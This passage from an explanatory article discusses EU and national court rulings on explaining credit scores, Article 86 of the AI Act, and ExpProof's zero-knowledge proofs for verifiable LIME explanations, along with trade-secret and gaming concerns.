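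The Court did not adopt the expert's list. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be useless if customers could not check what companies told them. Under the judgment, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. EU law therefore rules out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

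This arrangement gives the material for a replay to someone who can use it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff must keep it confidential even after leaving. But the judgment requires authorities only to decide what to disclose. An authority that read the formula without recalculating CK's score could still pass on a false explanation.

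### Later rulings in Austria and Germany

National courts have since had to decide who can use this right. In a case before Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), a man had asked a credit agency for information in 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and a poor score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice. A lower court held that he was entitled to an explanation. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling on June 11, 2026. It held that the possibility of a decision was not enough and that the lower court had not established that any concrete decision had affected him.

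Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the credit agency SCHUFA in four appeals on October 21, 2026, and a court in Dresden must now rehear the cases. But according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the Federal Court, in its written reasons, rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other.

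The weights matter because ratings alone can mislead. SCHUFA's letters to the claimants in 2023 included a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or length of credit history. A reader who sees two types rated as risky might give them equal importance, even if one accounts for 60% of the score and the other for 5%.

The court also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. A refused applicant could learn little from even an entirely faithful explanation of the base score, because the lender received a different score.

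Applicants also have trouble proving that a score caused a refusal, because they cannot see how the bank decided. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026), a commentary published before the Federal Court of Justice ruled, argued that German civil courts had mostly carried on as before despite the EU judgments. The Federal Court partly confirmed this when, as Rijo reports, it named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. It also made causation easier to prove. If a refusal follows shortly after SCHUFA sends a score, courts will presume that the score was the cause. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares the score and the refusal to lightning and thunder.

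Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the court for giving people a right to a detailed explanation only after a score has harmed them. This restriction also makes contradictory pairs harder to find, because the approved person in a pair may have no right to such an explanation.

The German cases concern a scoring model that SCHUFA has been replacing since spring 2026, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on November 20. Hubrig still expects the rulings to matter for a long time, because they interpret the GDPR, not just SCHUFA's old formula.

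### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions that software makes alone, including scores that largely determine what another company does. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. This right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, published on agentliability-eu.pages.dev. The leasing industry association Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A borrower could therefore use Article 86 when a loan officer made the final decision after seeing a model's score.

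Whether she can use it yet is less clear. The guide gives August 2, 2026, as the starting date, but it was written before the EU changed the timetable. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a delay until December 2, 2027, for Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, as they apply to credit scoring and similar uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

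On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August. A lender could object that the delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so no credit model falls under Article 86 yet. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR than under Article 86 if a score largely determined the decision.

### Proofs about a secret model

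A lender can prove how it calculated an explanation without showing anyone its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this with two cryptographic tools. The first, a commitment, is a short string calculated from the model's weights. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot later claim that it came from different weights. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, lets the lender show that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data.

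Their system explains decisions with a version of LIME, in four steps:

1. The bank commits to its model's weights before any customer applies. The general structure of the model is public. The settings of the explanation method are either public or covered by a commitment.
2. The customer sends her data and a random number. The bank combines her number with a secret one that it committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate imaginary applicants similar to her. Neither side can steer the selection.
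3. The bank runs its model on the imaginary applicants and fits a weighted sum to the answers. The factors with the largest weights, positive or negative, become the explanation.
4. The bank sends the customer the decision, the explanation and the proof. Her software checks the proof against the commitment.

The fitted weights w should make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ πᵢ × (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + |w|

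Here zᵢ is an imaginary applicant, f(zᵢ) is the model's answer, and w·zᵢ is the answer from the weighted sum. In standard LIME, πᵢ is larger for applicants who are more like the customer. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes unimportant weights to zero.

Proving every step of the search for the best weights would be slow, so the bank proves that its result is close to the best possible. It supplies a lower bound on the quantity that the search minimizes. If the bank's weights give 10.02 and the lower bound is 10.00, the result is within 0.02 of the best possible. The proof also covers how the bank generated the imaginary applicants and the model's answers for them.

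LIME can fail when an applicant is far from the approval threshold, because the model may refuse all the imaginary applicants too, leaving no differences to explain. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model around that point. Yadav and colleagues measured the average cost of both for small neural networks, using 300 imaginary applicants per explanation:

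| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Checking a proof takes little enough computation to run on a customer's phone, but creating one took 1.17 minutes on the researchers' 64-processor server. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 refusals would take 195 hours if the server handled them one at a time. The researchers' networks had two layers of 16 units and used 14 to 23 fields, far fewer than the hundreds in some credit models. Creating proofs for a model with hundreds of fields could take much longer.

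### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof prevents a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from trying different random samples until LIME produces a harmless-looking reason. If everyone sees the same commitment, the bank also can't show auditors a fairer model than the one it uses for customers.

But a valid proof shows only that the bank followed the method, not that the method gives a faithful explanation. In Blattner and colleagues' tests on complex credit models, LIME did only slightly better than random choice, and a bank could attach a valid proof to each of those weak explanations.

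Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat faithfulness as a separate requirement. They also warn that a bank could train a biased model so that its explanations hide the bias. The commitment would then bind the bank to the biased model, and every proof would still be valid. Ruling this out would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model.

In a hybrid system, the proof has to cover more than the model. If a minimum-income rule refuses an applicant before the model runs, a valid proof about the model does not explain the refusal. Even when the factors are calculated correctly, an employee could choose the wrong phrase to describe them. A lender could therefore commit to its rules and its list of available reasons as well as its model. It could also commit to each decision record on the day it creates it, so that it could not alter the record unnoticed before a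 replay.

### Secrecy and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet Austria and SCHUFA both argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets. This objection is stronger the more a company has to disclose. A competitor might be able to copy a simple scorecard from the formula, the intervals and a list of other people's scores. The relative weights of a few types of data reveal much less, and a customer rarely needs more than that to understand why she failed.

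A company can also let an authority inspect the model in confidence, or use a cryptographic proof. *ExpProof* guarantees that the proof leaks nothing about the weights beyond what the decisions and explanations already reveal. A competitor who collected thousands of explanations could still learn a good deal about the model, so a proof reduces the conflict between secrecy and verification but doesn't eliminate it.

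The other objection is that applicants will game the system once they know what counts. A lender should want some of these changes in behaviour. An applicant who learns that missed payments lowered her score and then pays on time becomes a better risk. But SCHUFA's data include the number of addresses a person has used in business dealings. Someone who learned that this counted against him could have all his orders sent to one address without becoming more likely to repay a loan.

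Gaming is therefore a real problem for factors that are easy to change and only loosely connected with repayment. Keeping these factors secret is a weak defence, because applicants can learn about them from each other. Secrecy also lets the lender avoid justifying them.
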